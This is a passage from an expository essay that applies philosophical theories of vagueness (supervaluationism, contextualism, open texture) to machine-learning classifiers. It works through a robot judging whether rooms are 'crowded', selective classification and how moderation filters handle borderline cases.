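The last row is step 2 of the sorites. Every sharpening contains a counterexample to it, so it is false, and the argument is unsound even though the rules it uses are unchanged. The row above it, the claim that there is a cutoff, is true because every sharpening has one. But the cutoff's location varies between sharpenings, so no statement that names it is true.

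Fine offers two reasons why step 2 still looks true. The first is that any number that refutes it seems arbitrary. This has little to do with vagueness, since it seems just as arbitrary which straw breaks the camel's back. The second is that the refuting number changes from one sharpening to the next, so a person who looks for it never finds it.

The standard objection is that "there is a cutoff" is exactly what the theory was supposed to deny. Supervaluationists answer by distinguishing two claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out roughly as follows:

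- It is true that, for some *n*, the hall is crowded with *n* people and not with *n* − 1.
- For some *n*, it is true that the hall is crowded with *n* people and not with *n* − 1.

They accept the first and reject the second, and they hold that only the second would give the word a sharp boundary.

The reply is consistent, but it requires supervaluationists to accept that a "there is" statement can be true without any true instance, just as they accept that "Room A is crowded or it is not" can be true when neither half is. Ordinarily, if something of a certain kind exists, then some particular thing is of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics doubt that it is honest to assert that there is a threshold and then add that one does not really mean it. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe accepts that the result is counterintuitive but defends it by arguing that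 the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

The pattern looks less strange in the robot's version space, where each of the 20 rules has a cutoff but no single cutoff is shared by all of them. This isn't puzzling, because it describes a collection of rules. The objection has force only when supervaluationists also identify truth with agreement across the collection.

### What becomes of truth and logic

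That identification also conflicts with the principle behind Dorr's argument for bivalence, that "Room A is crowded" is true if and only if Room A is crowded. Supervaluationists accept that Room A either is crowded or is not. If the principle held for both "Room A is crowded" and "Room A is not crowded", one of them would have to be true, and there would be no gap. Supervaluationists therefore give up the principle for borderline cases.

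Some familiar reasoning fails too once the language contains the word "definitely". Roberts explains the trouble with an example about baldness, which carries over to Room A:

1. If "Room A is crowded" is true, it is true on every sharpening, so Room A is definitely crowded.
2. If "Room A is not crowded" is true, Room A is, for the same reason, definitely not crowded.
3. Room A is crowded or it is not.
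4. Therefore Room A is definitely crowded or definitely not crowded.

The conclusion is false, since Room A is borderline. Proof by cases fails here. This rule lets a person draw a conclusion from "A or B" after deriving it from A and from B separately. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, extends the criticism to the rule for reasoning from "there is a such-and-such", which mathematicians use whenever they write "call it *k*".

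One remedy is to redefine validity. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, argues that an argument should count as valid if, on each sharpening taken separately, it never leads from truth to falsehood. By that test, the first step above, from "crowded" to "definitely crowded", is invalid. On the cutoff of 50, Room A is crowded, but it is not definitely crowded, because other admissible cutoffs exclude it. The mistake is therefore in that step, and proof by cases remains valid.

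Roberts prefers to give up the truth-value gaps. The solution to the sorites needs only the claim that whatever is supertrue is true and whatever is false on every sharpening is false, not that all other statements lack a truth value. Williamson had thought this version would collapse into epistemicism, which Roberts denies. For a classifier the difference would be small, because the word's meaning would not favour either label for Room A, whether or not one of them is true.

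Fine no longer holds the 1975 theory and now treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases, not of any single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still thinks that nobody can deny "it is crowded or it is not" for any one headcount, but he denies the statement that joins all these claims with "and", because it implies a sharp cutoff. The 1975 theory remains more useful for machine learning, since learning theorists independently arrived at a method with the same structure.

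### Learning by disagreement

The method is El-Yaniv and Wiener's strict policy of giving a verdict only when every rule in the version space agrees. The inputs on which the rules differ form the region of disagreement, which in the robot's case is the headcounts from 41 to 59.

The learner can apply the policy without listing its rules. It can add Room A to the training data, first with the label "crowded" and then with "not crowded", and check each time whether some rule still fits all the data. If both checks succeed, the rules disagree and the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this shortcut for linear classifiers, which are too numerous to list and separate two kinds of input with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A supervaluationist tests for a borderline case in much the same way, by asking whether one admissible sharpening of the word includes the case and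 another excludes it.

If one rule in the repertoire is the true one, the policy never errs, and no other policy with that guarantee has greater coverage. The second claim holds because any policy with that guarantee must abstain wherever two surviving rules disagree. Both rules fit the training labels, so either could be the true one, and any answer would be wrong in at least one of those situations.

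El-Yaniv and Wiener also calculate how much the learner will answer. Suppose the repertoire is finite and the learner has seen *m* labelled examples, drawn at random from the same source as the inputs it will meet later. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/*m*) × (0.69 × *N* + ln(1/δ)),

where *N* is the number of rules or the number of possible inputs, whichever is smaller. If rooms hold between 1 and 100 people and the robot considers every possible cutoff, *N* is 100. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the robot will answer for at least 92.8 per cent of rooms. With 10,000 examples the figure rises to 99.3 per cent.

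Coverage can be much worse when the repertoire is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe inputs spread along two arcs that curve towards each other, where the true rule is a straight line between them. However many examples the learner sees, the rules that fit them agree on only a vanishing share of new inputs, so coverage is zero. The guarantee against error still holds, but only because the learner never answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that coverage can be high for other data, such as inputs drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

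New labels can only remove rules from the version space, so the region of disagreement never grows. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) uses this fact to prove tighter bounds on the region's size. Fine puts a similar condition on language: when people make a word more precise, whatever was already true must stay true. A community can then settle a new case without correcting its old records.

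The two accounts differ on how far the shrinking can go. If all headcounts from 1 to 100 are equally common and the ten from 45 to 54 are borderline, a supervaluationist will allow at most 90 per cent coverage, however many examples there are. The formula gives 99.3 per cent. It can exceed that limit because it assumes that every room in the sample has a true label, including rooms with 50 people, which a supervaluationist would say have none.

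### Nineteen disputed counts, ten borderline ones

The robot's rules classify 19 headcounts differently, but only ten of these are borderline. Labelling a room with 44 people "not crowded" and one with 55 "crowded" settles the other nine, as before, and leaves only the rules with cutoffs from 45 to 55.

| People in 100 m² | Number of counts | With the original labels | With 44 and 55 labelled too | Source of the original dispute |
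|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 44 | 4 | no verdict | not crowded | too few examples |
| 45 to 54 | 10 | no verdict | no verdict | the meaning of "crowded" |
| 55 to 59 | 5 | no verdict | crowded | too few examples |

An epistemicist would also have the robot abstain on those ten counts, but out of caution about a fact that nobody can know. On the supervaluationist view, the robot has already learned everything the word determines, and a label for Room A would add something new to what the word determines.

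The original robot gives the same "no verdict" for 43 people as for 52, and nothing in its version space distinguishes the two kinds of dispute. The obvious way to find out is to ask the trainers, as in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples it wants people to label. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a learner that requests a label only when it cannot infer the answer from the labels it already has. Such a robot would never request a label for a room with 70 people, but it would for 43 and 52. If the trainers may answer "borderline" as well as "crowded" or "not crowded", their answers will show which disputes come from the word itself. If they have to choose one of the two labels, the data will not record the distinction.

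Forced labels have different consequences on this view than on epistemicism. Suppose one trainer calls 48 people a crowd. Because 48 is borderline, the label sharpens the word's meaning without misusing the word. The remaining cutoffs run from 45 to 48, and the robot will now call Room A crowded without hesitation. That may be a reasonable policy, but the trainer chose it, so it would be misleading to present it as something the robot discovered about crowding.

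Suppose that a second trainer, working separately, says that 53 people are not a crowd. This label is equally permissible, but no cutoff fits both labels, so the version space is empty. The usual diagnosis would be that one trainer made an error. A supervaluationist would say that each label was admissible but their combination is not, because it breaks a penumbral connection.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's method can be used even when no rule fits all the labels. It keeps every rule whose number of training errors is close to the lowest achieved, and answers only where all of these rules give the same answer. Suppose a training set has one room each at 40, 44, 48, 53, 55 and 60 people, labelled as above. The cutoffs from 45 to 48 contradict only the second trainer, and 54 and 55 contradict only the first, while every other cutoff makes at least two errors. The six best cutoffs give different answers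 for exactly the headcounts from 45 to 54. In this small example, combining the trainers' conflicting labels therefore identifies the borderline region, which neither trainer's labels showed alone.

The guarantee is weaker than before. With high probability, the classifier matches the best rule in the repertoire wherever it answers, but the best rule may be wrong. If several rules tie for best, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv require the classifier to match all of them. A supervaluationist can turn this requirement into a standard for vague words by replacing "best" with "admissible". The standard can be guaranteed if the trainers label only clear cases and the repertoire contains every admissible sharpening. All the admissible sharpenings then fit the labels and stay in the version space, so any verdict on which the whole version space agrees is supertrue.

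### Who decides what is admissible

The guarantee is only as reliable as the list of admissible sharpenings. Fine treats admissibility as a basic, undefined notion. Varzi calls the question of which sharpenings are admissible notoriously difficult, in practice and in principle. Roberts's conditions help less than they seem to, since they rely on knowing which cases are clear. In ordinary speech, admissibility depends on how the community uses the word, not on a decision by any person or body. The word "admissible" is also vague itself.

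Survey data can narrow the question. In the earlier survey example, the share of speakers who call a room crowded rises evenly from zero at 40 people to 100 per cent at 60. If a case is clear when at least nine in ten speakers agree about it, the fifteen headcounts from 43 to 57 are borderline. If three in four is enough, only the nine headcounts from 46 to 54 are borderline. Someone still has to choose the level of agreement, much as an epistemicist has to choose a rule for turning usage into a cutoff. But the choice matters less here, because Room A is borderline at both levels, whereas different epistemicist rules gave it opposite labels.

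In 2013, Igor Douven and colleagues used Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces to explain borderline cases. In this theory, distance represents dissimilarity, and a thing falls under the concept whose prototype, or best example, is nearest. A concept often has many equally good prototypes, and each way of choosing one prototype per concept divides the space differently. Things that fall under the same concept on every choice are clear cases, and the rest are borderline.

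Suppose rooms with 20 to 30 people are equally good examples of "not crowded", and rooms with 70 to 80 are equally good examples of "crowded". Choosing 20 and 70 puts the boundary halfway between them, at 45. Choosing 30 and 80 puts it at 55, and every other choice puts it somewhere between 45 and 55. If a room exactly on the boundary counts as crowded, the borderline headcounts are again 45 to 54.

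The advantage of this method is that people can usually point to a typical crowded room even if they could never name a cutoff. Somebody still has to judge where the typical examples end, but the result is less sensitive to that judgement because each boundary lies halfway between two prototypes. If the typical crowded rooms went up to 84 people instead of 80, the highest boundary would move by only two, to 57.

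People may also disagree about which sharpenings to admit. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, represent a standpoint as a set of sharpenings compatible with a point of view, which can include explicit definitions and conversational assumptions. If one team of trainers admits cutoffs from 45 to 50 and another admits those from 50 to 55, Room A is crowded from the first team's standpoint and borderline from the second's. Pooling the two sets makes it borderline. A company that trains a filter for "harmful" posts must decide whether to pool whenever it combines labels from different teams. Pooling is the cautious option, but it leaves the filter with definite verdicts on fewer posts.

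A more basic objection, which Varzi traces to David Sanford and to Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore, is that precise versions of a word cannot explain a vague one. Having borderline cases is part of the meaning of "small", and no precise replacement has any. Fine gives the best reply, which is that the ways a word could be made more precise are already part of its meaning. He compares a vague word to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. A person can understand the notes without drawing any of the completed pictures. Similarly, none of the robot's cutoffs has to match anybody's concept of crowding, as long as together they show what the concept leaves open.

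### When a sharpening is missing

The robot can give a verdict that the word does not support if its repertoire lacks an admissible sharpening. Suppose it considers no cutoff from 53 to 55. After the trainers have labelled 44 and 55, only the cutoffs from 45 to 52 remain, and they all make Room A crowded, so the robot answers "crowded". This verdict is neither true nor false, whereas it would be false if there were one true rule and the repertoire lacked it. The robot has sharpened the word because of a gap in its repertoire, without anyone having decided to.

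A repertoire can omit some admissible sharpenings and still abstain in the right places, as long as it includes the most extreme ones. For "crowded" measured by headcount, there are only two extremes, the cutoffs 45 and 55, and they give different verdicts on all ten borderline counts. "Harmful" has no single scale. Its sharpenings can differ over whether embarrassment counts, how likely an injury has to be, or whose interests matter, so a designer can't easily list the extremes. Agreement among the rules in the repertoire doesn't show that it includes them all.

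Surplus rules cause the opposite problem. If the repertoire includes a rule on which 47 people are a crowd and 48 are not, labels for clear cases will never remove it. The robot would give the same individual verdicts and abstain on the same ten counts, but the penumbral connection that if 47 people make a crowd, so do 48, would no longer hold on every rule. Designers can prevent this by building such connections into the repertoire, as the restriction to cutoffs does.

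It is hard to avoid overlooking some sharpenings with large neural networks, because nobody can examine every rule that such a network could learn. Engineers often train several copies from different random starting points and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Five copies might learn cutoffs of 47, 48, 50, 51 and 52. All five would classify Room A as crowded, even though it is not crowded under three admissible cutoffs that none of them learned.

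## Contextualism: the line moves with the context

Supervaluationists treat every cutoff for "crowded" from 45 to 55 people as equally admissible. Contextualists point out that people using the word on a particular occasion often settle on at least a rough standard, and hold that this standard determines whether what those people say is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a vague word's boundary to the horizon, which moves as an observer walks towards it.

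Everyone accepts that the standard for applying some words shifts with context. A man can be tall for a cyclist but not for a basketball player. Åkerman (2012), in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, shows that this kind of shift is different from vagueness. The phrase "tall for an American professional basketball player in 2010" specifies the comparison group but is still vague. An invented word that meant "above the exact average height of the group under discussion" would shift from group to group without being vague. To explain vagueness, contextualists therefore need a shift that continues after speakers have fixed the comparison group.

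Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) described such a shift in *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000). In her example, a casting agent rejects an actor for the part of Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all, because the actor is "not bald". The next day the same actor auditions to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little hair, and the agent says that he looks the part because he is bald. The agent means "bald for a man" on both days, and only the purpose has changed.

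### The inspector and the host

Suppose a fire inspector and a party host both look into Room A, which has 52 people in it. The inspector wants everyone to be able to reach the exits and uses a cutoff of 45. The host wants the guests to have space to dance and uses a cutoff of 55. The inspector says the room is crowded, and the host says it is not. Each statement is true by the speaker's context standard, because 52 is above the inspector's cutoff and below the host's.

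| People in 100 m² | Inspector (cutoff 45) | Host (cutoff 55) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or fewer | not crowded | not crowded |
| 45 to 54 | crowded | not crowded |
| 55 or more | crowded | crowded |

The opposite verdicts do not conflict, much as one person can truthfully say "it is raining here" while someone in another city truthfully denies it. Contextualists disagree about how close this comparison is. According to Åkerman, indexical contextualists think that the two speakers express different propositions, as they would with "here". Non-indexical contextualists think that one speaker asserts the same proposition that the other denies, but that it is true by one standard and false by the other. On either view, someone who finds the entry "crowded: no" in a log needs to know whose standard produced it.

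The inspector and the host can still have a real dispute. If they have to decide together whether to admit more guests, they need a shared standard. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* describes a theory in which people in this position use sentences like "it's crowded" to negotiate how to apply the word. They may agree on every fact about the room and disagree only about which standard should govern the decision, and one of them may have a much stronger case for their standard.

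A classifier whose input does not include who is asking cannot always answer both the inspector and the host correctly. For each headcount from 45 to 54, either label is wrong by one of their standards. If the two ask about these headcounts equally often, the classifier will be wrong on half of those questions, wherever the cutoff is. More training examples would not help, because the classifier would still lack information about who is asking.

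### What moves the cutoff

Hans Kamp founded contextualism in 1981, after giving up his earlier supervaluationist theory because it did not explain why small steps seem harmless. On his later theory, speakers share a background of things they take for granted. To assess "if 52 people make a crowd, so do 51", a listener adds to the background that 52 people make a crowd, and against that background it is true that 51 do too. Every step of a sorites is therefore true. To block the absurd conclusion, Kamp had to let a general statement be false even though all its instances are true. Graff would rather avoid such a radical revision of logic.

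Kamp's idea that verdicts enter a record and constrain later ones is also central to Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006). Shapiro holds that in a borderline case a competent speaker can apply the word or deny that it applies without misusing it, and that the verdict is true in that conversation if the others accept it. (Shapiro calls this freedom "open texture", although Waismann used the term for unforeseen cases.) The mechanism comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined speakers accepting that France is hexagonal but later refusing to call Italy boot-shaped. Their refusal raises the standard of precision, and the remark about France is removed from the record.

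Diana Raffman originally located the shift in the speaker's mind. Kennedy (2006) explains in *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity* that, on Raffman's account, people judge a single colour patch by its likeness to a typical red or a typical orange, but they judge two neighbouring patches by whether they match. When a speaker moving along a series of patches switches from "red" to "orange", they immediately count several patches they had just called red as orange too, so no boundary ever appears between the two patches in view.

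Raffman later abandoned contextualism. According to Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words*, in her 2014 theory a vague word has many permissible stopping places at once, even in a fixed context, and none is mandatory. In her phrase, "the semantics is multiple, not variable". One speaker may stop calling a room crowded when it holds fewer than 50 people, and another when it holds fewer than 53. Both use the word competently, and neither creates a boundary, even for that occasion.

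Graff explains the shift by people's interests. On her analysis, "expensive" means "costs significantly more than is typical", and what counts as significant depends on what someone cares about. If a man wants to make a pot of coffee, one grain more or less cannot matter to him, and it seems that whenever *n* grains are enough, *n* − 1 are too. If he wants to use the same coffee to tip a finely calibrated balance, that no longer seems true.

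She adds a similarity constraint, which says that two things must fall on the same side of the line when their similarity is salient, meaning that someone is attending to it. The cutoff therefore cannot lie between two neighbouring cases while someone is comparing them, because the comparison makes their similarity salient. Graff imagines an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, and receives a painted spectrum from red to orange. If the collector deliberates over where to cut it, no place will seem right, but if she cuts it in half without thinking, she can truthfully say afterwards that the red part hangs in the red room.

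These theories differ on whether a context contains a cutoff. According to Sweeney's *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance*, Shapiro and the early Raffman hold that it never does, while Graff holds that it contains one nobody can find. Graff's view is thus close to epistemicism, with a hidden line that moves with the context.

### The forced march

In a forced march, a speaker must judge every item of a sorites series in turn. Suppose a hall of 100 square metres starts with 60 people, who leave one at a time. The speaker has to switch verdicts before the hall is empty. She says "crowded" at 50 and "not crowded" at 49. On another day she might switch at 52 or 47, and nobody would think she had forgotten what the word means. Yet she has given different verdicts on two almost identical halls, and she seems to have contradicted herself from one day to the next.

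Contextualists can count all her verdicts as true. On Shapiro's theory, calling 49 people "not crowded" removes "50 people make it crowded" from the record, along with a few of the verdicts before it. Shapiro expects she would take them back if someone asked her again. On Raffman's early theory, the switch puts her in a new state of mind, in which she would also call 50 "not crowded". Verdicts from different days belong to different contexts, so they do not contradict each other either.

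Åkerman doubts that the verdicts have to be true. Someone who must answer without adequate grounds can give an acceptable but untrue answer without being incompetent. He raises a similar doubt about the contextualist explanation of the sorites. People who notice that two halls are alike are inclined to judge them alike, which is enough to explain why every step looks right, whether or not the cutoff moves. Both points are hard to answer. The forced march is good evidence that speakers' verdicts shift, but an epistemicist can accept that and still hold that the cutoff does not move.

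Sweeney objects that when "50 is crowded" and "49 is not crowded" clash, nothing about a record determines that it should keep the later verdict and drop the earlier one. It is also unclear what, if anything, replaces the dropped verdicts. If the record loses the entries for 50, 51 and 52, no two neighbouring halls have opposite verdicts. But if it shows that the speaker would now call those halls "not crowded", a sharp line reappears between 52 and 53.

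Sweeney concludes that contextualists should stop requiring speakers to treat very similar cases the same way. He draws on the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, who observed that speakers using a vague word never have to draw a line between two very similar things, but that it doesn't follow that drawing one is a mistake. A speaker can insist that, for today, 50 people are a crowd and 49 are not, without misusing the word.

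This disagreement bears on every classifier with a fixed threshold, because such a classifier always separates some pair of neighbouring cases. Suppose a moderator compares two nearly identical borderline posts and finds that a filter blocked one as "harmful" and published the other. The filter's verdicts cannot both be right under Graff's constraint once someone is comparing the posts, but they can under Sweeney's principle.

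### The standard as an input

A contextualist would give the classifier the context along with the case. For "crowded", the rule could be written as

*f*(*x*, *c*) = "crowded" if *n*(*x*) ≥ *k*(*c*), and "not crowded" otherwise,

where *n*(*x*) is the number of people in room *x* and *k*(*c*) is the cutoff in context *c*.

The training labels need the same extra information. Suppose the inspector labels a room with 40 people "not crowded" and one with 48 "crowded", while the host labels 54 "not crowded" and 60 "crowded". If the designer pools the four labels, no cutoff fits them all, because 48 is labeled "crowded" and 54 is labeled "not crowded". A supervaluationist would say that the two trainers had sharpened the word in incompatible ways. A contextualist would say that both trainers were right and that the designer failed to record who supplied which label.

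With that information restored, the robot has two version spaces. The inspector's contains the cutoffs from 41 to 48, all of which make Room A crowded. The host's contains the cutoffs from 55 to 60, all of which make it not crowded. The robot can now answer both people about Room A, even under the strict policy of answering only when every remaining rule agrees. It still abstains on rooms of 41 to 47 people for the inspector and 55 to 59 for the host, but more labels from the same person could settle those cases.

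Deciding what belongs in *c* is hard. Graff calls the question of whose interests fix the standard delicate and mostly leaves it aside, but a designer has to answer it. When a venue's owner asks the robot whether a room is crowded, the relevant interests may be those of the owner, the guests or the fire service, and the owner may prefer whichever gives the most lenient standard. The same problem arises when a person uploads an intimate image of somebody else and the classifier has to apply a standard of consent.

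There are also limits to how far context can move the line. Graff requires every standard to fit the clear cases, so no purpose can make "green" true of the sun's colour, or "crowded" true of a hall of 100 square metres with three people in it. Someone who gives the robot a cutoff of 3 has changed the meaning of "crowded".

Some recent classifiers do take their standard as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A developer can change the standard by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. A forum for trauma surgeons and a children's game could therefore use the same model and get opposite verdicts on the same photograph of a wound, and both verdicts could be correct.

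A written policy is only partly like a contextualist's context. In a conversation, the participants' interests and the verdicts they accept set the standard, but a company can write its policy alone and apply it to people who have never read it. A policy can also set a standard that the word's meaning doesn't allow, as the cutoff of 3 does. A platform is therefore more accurate when it tells a user that a post "breaks our policy on harm" than when it says the post "is harmful".

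### When the order of cases matters

The inspector and the host each brought a standard with them. Often nobody has one beforehand, and the first few verdicts set it. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* illustrates this with a row of wine bottles priced from 1 to 100 dollars. A speaker may call the 50-dollar bottle expensive or not expensive. Once she has called it expensive and her listeners have agreed, she must also call the 51-dollar bottle expensive. She may no longer call the 49-dollar bottle "not expensive", because it is too similar to the 50-dollar one, but she may decline to judge it.

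Suppose that the robot follows the same rules, that every cutoff from 45 to 55 is open at the start of a conversation, and that two rooms count as too similar for opposite verdicts if their headcounts differ by one or two. Its verdict on Room A, with 52 people, then depends on what it has already said:

| Earlier verdict in the conversation | Cutoffs still open | What the robot may say of Room A |
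|---|---|---|
| none | 45 to 55 | either label, or no verdict |
| 49 people: crowded | 45 to 49 | crowded |
| 55 people: crowded | 45 to 55 | either label, or no verdict |
| 53 people: crowded | 45 to 53 | crowded, or no verdict |
| 53 people: not crowded | 54 to 55 | not crowded |

The second and last rows give opposite results for the same room. The robot broke no rule in either conversation, and its verdicts within each are consistent. Raffman and two psychologists found by experiment that people's verdicts also depend on order.

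Whether this is a fault depends on who is affected. It helps two people planning a party, because an early verdict gives them a shared standard that either can object to. It is much harder to defend when the cases come from strangers. If a platform blocks one person's post because of what someone else posted earlier, it treats the blocked person arbitrarily, and neither person had a chance to reject the standard. A user can also keep opening new conversations until the robot gives a convenient first verdict. For decisions about strangers, the designer should fix the standard before the first case arrives.

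A user could play a worse trick on a robot that had to give the same verdict on any two rooms differing by one person. The user could start with 60 people and remove one at a time until the robot called an empty hall crowded. Allowing the robot to abstain prevents this. After calling 53 people a crowd, it can decline to judge 52 and 51 and then call 50 "not crowded", because 50 is no longer too similar to 53. It should also judge clear cases the same way, whatever it has said before.

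Shapiro handles a switch by removing earlier verdicts from the record, which suits conversation better than action. If the robot has already made fifty people leave a room, removing the verdict does not undo that. A designer who lets later verdicts override earlier ones therefore needs a second, permanent log of what the robot decided and did.

### Holding the context fixed

Critics object that vagueness remains even when the context stays the same. The simplest version of this objection fixes only the comparison group, and it fails because the interests, verdicts or states of mind that contextualists appeal to can still change. The philosopher Jason Stanley proposed a better version in 2003. Adapted to the hall, it runs: "With 60 people the hall is crowded, and if it is, then with 59 it is too, and if it is with 59, then with 58 it is too", and so on. The word "too" should keep the meaning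 constant, just as "John likes you, and Bill does too" cannot mean that they like different people. The argument remains just as tempting, although the meaning of "crowded" has had no chance to shift.

Non-indexical contextualists can reply that vague words do not work like "you", so the rule about "too" does not apply to them. Åkerman reports Elia Zardini's revised argument, which avoids this reply by adding "relative to the current standings of the relevant contextual factors" to the first clause. Contextualists can answer that nobody has trustworthy intuitions about such a technical sentence, or that the words describing the context are also vague.

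The second answer is better, and policy-reading classifiers illustrate it. A developer can hold the policy, the model and the conversation constant. If the policy uses "at least 45 people", no borderline headcounts remain, but only because a number has replaced the vague word. If it uses "too full for people to leave quickly", a new sorites arises for "quickly". This answer explains where the remaining vagueness comes from, but accepting it means conceding that recording the context will not remove every borderline case.

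Sainsbury suggested another way to stop the shift: present the steps of the sorites in random order. Listeners then do not notice that they are treating neighbouring cases differently and feel no pressure to adjust. This is awkward for theories on which the paradox depends on a shift during the argument. Graff can still say that one of the steps is false, because on her view there is a cutoff whether or not anyone is looking for it, but it is harder for her to explain why the shuffled steps all seem true.

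Ordinary reasoning can also fail if the context shifts too easily. Åkerman gives the example of someone who looks at two borderline books, calls the first one red, then the second, and concludes that both are red. The conclusion does not follow if the standard moved between the two judgements. An inspector who reports that twelve rooms in a building are crowded has the same problem if the robot's standard drifted between rooms, since there may be no single standard by which all twelve are crowded. The standard therefore needs to stay the same across verdicts that somebody will later count or compare.

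Rosanna Keefe, a supervaluationist, has criticized all contextualist theories for postulating these shifts. Shapiro replies in *Vagueness and Context* that her arguments assume too narrow a conception of context.

### Contextualism combined with other theories

Another objection is that contextualism is not a rival to the other theories, because any of them can adopt it. Contextualists largely accept that the other theories can adopt it. Graff believes every statement is true or false, but she shows that a supervaluationist could use her similarity constraint by excluding any sharpening that separates a salient pair. Kennedy thinks Raffman's early account could be combined with supervaluationism and is in principle compatible with an epistemic view too.

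Graff defends the addition on the grounds that it explains something the other theories do not. Williamson explains why nobody can find the cutoff, but not knowing where it is does not explain why people believe, of each particular pair, that the cutoff is not there. People who do not know where a card is in a shuffled deck are not tempted to deny, of each position, that the card is there. Her complaint is fair, but Åkerman's point applies here too. The effect of similarity on people's judgements may explain the belief even if the cutoff does not move.

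The two kinds of theory help a designer with different questions. Suppose the inspector's policy says "about 45 people" and leaves the cutoffs from 43 to 47 open. Contextualism explains why the host's 55 is irrelevant to the inspector's question. It does not settle what the robot should say about a room with 45 people, which is crowded on three of those five cutoffs. Epistemicists and supervaluationists still disagree about that room.

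## Whether an unforeseen case is a borderline case

The doubt about Room A arises because headcounts form a series, with clear cases at each end and doubtful ones in between. All three theories were built for series of this kind. Rooms B and C are doubtful because each differs from the training rooms in a respect that never varied during training. Room B holds 30 people in 25 square metres, while every training room measured 100. Room C holds 70 telepresence robots, while every training room held people. Many of the inputs that cause classifiers the most trouble differ from their training data in the same way. A theory designed for Room A may not apply to such cases.

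### What a speaker would have said

Under Peirce's 1902 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is vague when there are possible states of things about which it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker, had he thought of them, would have regarded them as excluded or allowed. The definition does not mention a scale. To apply it, one imagines putting a case to a competent speaker who has never considered it, and asks whether that person's habits of speech would determine the answer.

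Room C is a borderline case by Peirce's definition and Room B is not, even though the training data contain nothing like either of them. If someone had asked the trainers about Room B, with 30 people in a space five metres by five, the trainers would presumably have said straight away that it was crowded. They had never labelled such a room, but their habits already determined the answer. If someone had asked about Room C, with its 70 screens on wheels, the trainers would probably have hesitated, and no further facts about the room would have helped them.

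According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we should expect unfamiliar cases to be borderline quite often, because people leave their criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. One of its examples, which involves no series of small steps, is a two-headed man who loses one head. Whether he has been decapitated depends on whether "decapitate" means removing a head or making someone headless. Nobody has to choose between these meanings for people with one head, because both apply.

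It also warns that a seemingly indeterminate question may have an answer. The physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the old riddle of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, calling it indeterminate, and many physicists then gave up on a question they could have answered. A designer who assumes that every strange input lacks a correct label would make the same mistake about Room B.

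### Open texture

Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. He answered the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, and that nobody can define a concept so tightly that no doubt could ever arise.

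He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people's use of them fluctuates, and more accurate rules can remedy that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Such an agreement doesn't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance what will cause doubt. Suppose the trainers stipulate that a room is crowded if it holds at least 50 people per 100 square metres. The rule settles Room A and Room B but not Room C, because it doesn't specify whether a person who attends through a screen counts as one of the 50.

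Shapiro and Roberts trace many of the examples to a failed assumption. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Medical technology now allows these to be different women, and Blackburn thinks it pointless to ask which is the real mother. The robot's trainers similarly assumed that anyone attending a meeting had a body in the room.

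Ben-Yami complains that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and that he wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The first complaint seems fair for the cat example, since a biologist might be able to find out what the giant creature is. Many philosophers would say the same of gold, because they think the word refers to whatever has a certain underlying nature and that future science will decide the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts do not take sides on this, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. A cook, for example, groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Scientific research will not settle whether a telepresence robot adds to a crowd, even if it can settle what counts as gold.

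### The islanders and the bomber

Peirce's test assumes there is one thing the speaker would have said. A story published by the philosopher Mark Wilson in 1982, which Maher retells in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness*, casts doubt on this. A tribe of druids emigrated to a remote island, where they still speak an old form of English. They see a B-29 bomber in the sky and cry out that a great silver bird is falling. They go on calling aeroplanes birds even after they have mastered modern biology, and use "aves" for the class that includes chickens. In a second version, they first find the bomber on the ground in the jungle, with its crew sheltering inside. They call it a great silver house, and later maintain that some houses fly but that none of them are birds.

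In both versions the islanders think they are using their words as they always have, and their past use is consistent with both. Wilson concludes that before the bomber arrived there was no fact about whether it belonged to the extension of "bird". Maher adds that this claim concerns neither the islanders' knowledge nor vagueness.

The same accident could determine how trainers label Room C. If they first encounter telepresence robots blocking a fire exit, they may well call the room crowded, but if they first encounter them while checking the ventilation, they may say it is not crowded, since robots do not breathe. Either label would then appear in the training data as if it recorded what "crowded" had always meant.

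One could object that one of the two communities is wrong. This is plausible for "bird", which may always have meant the biological class, in which case the islanders should have corrected themselves once they had learned some biology. But there is no comparable science of houses or crowding.

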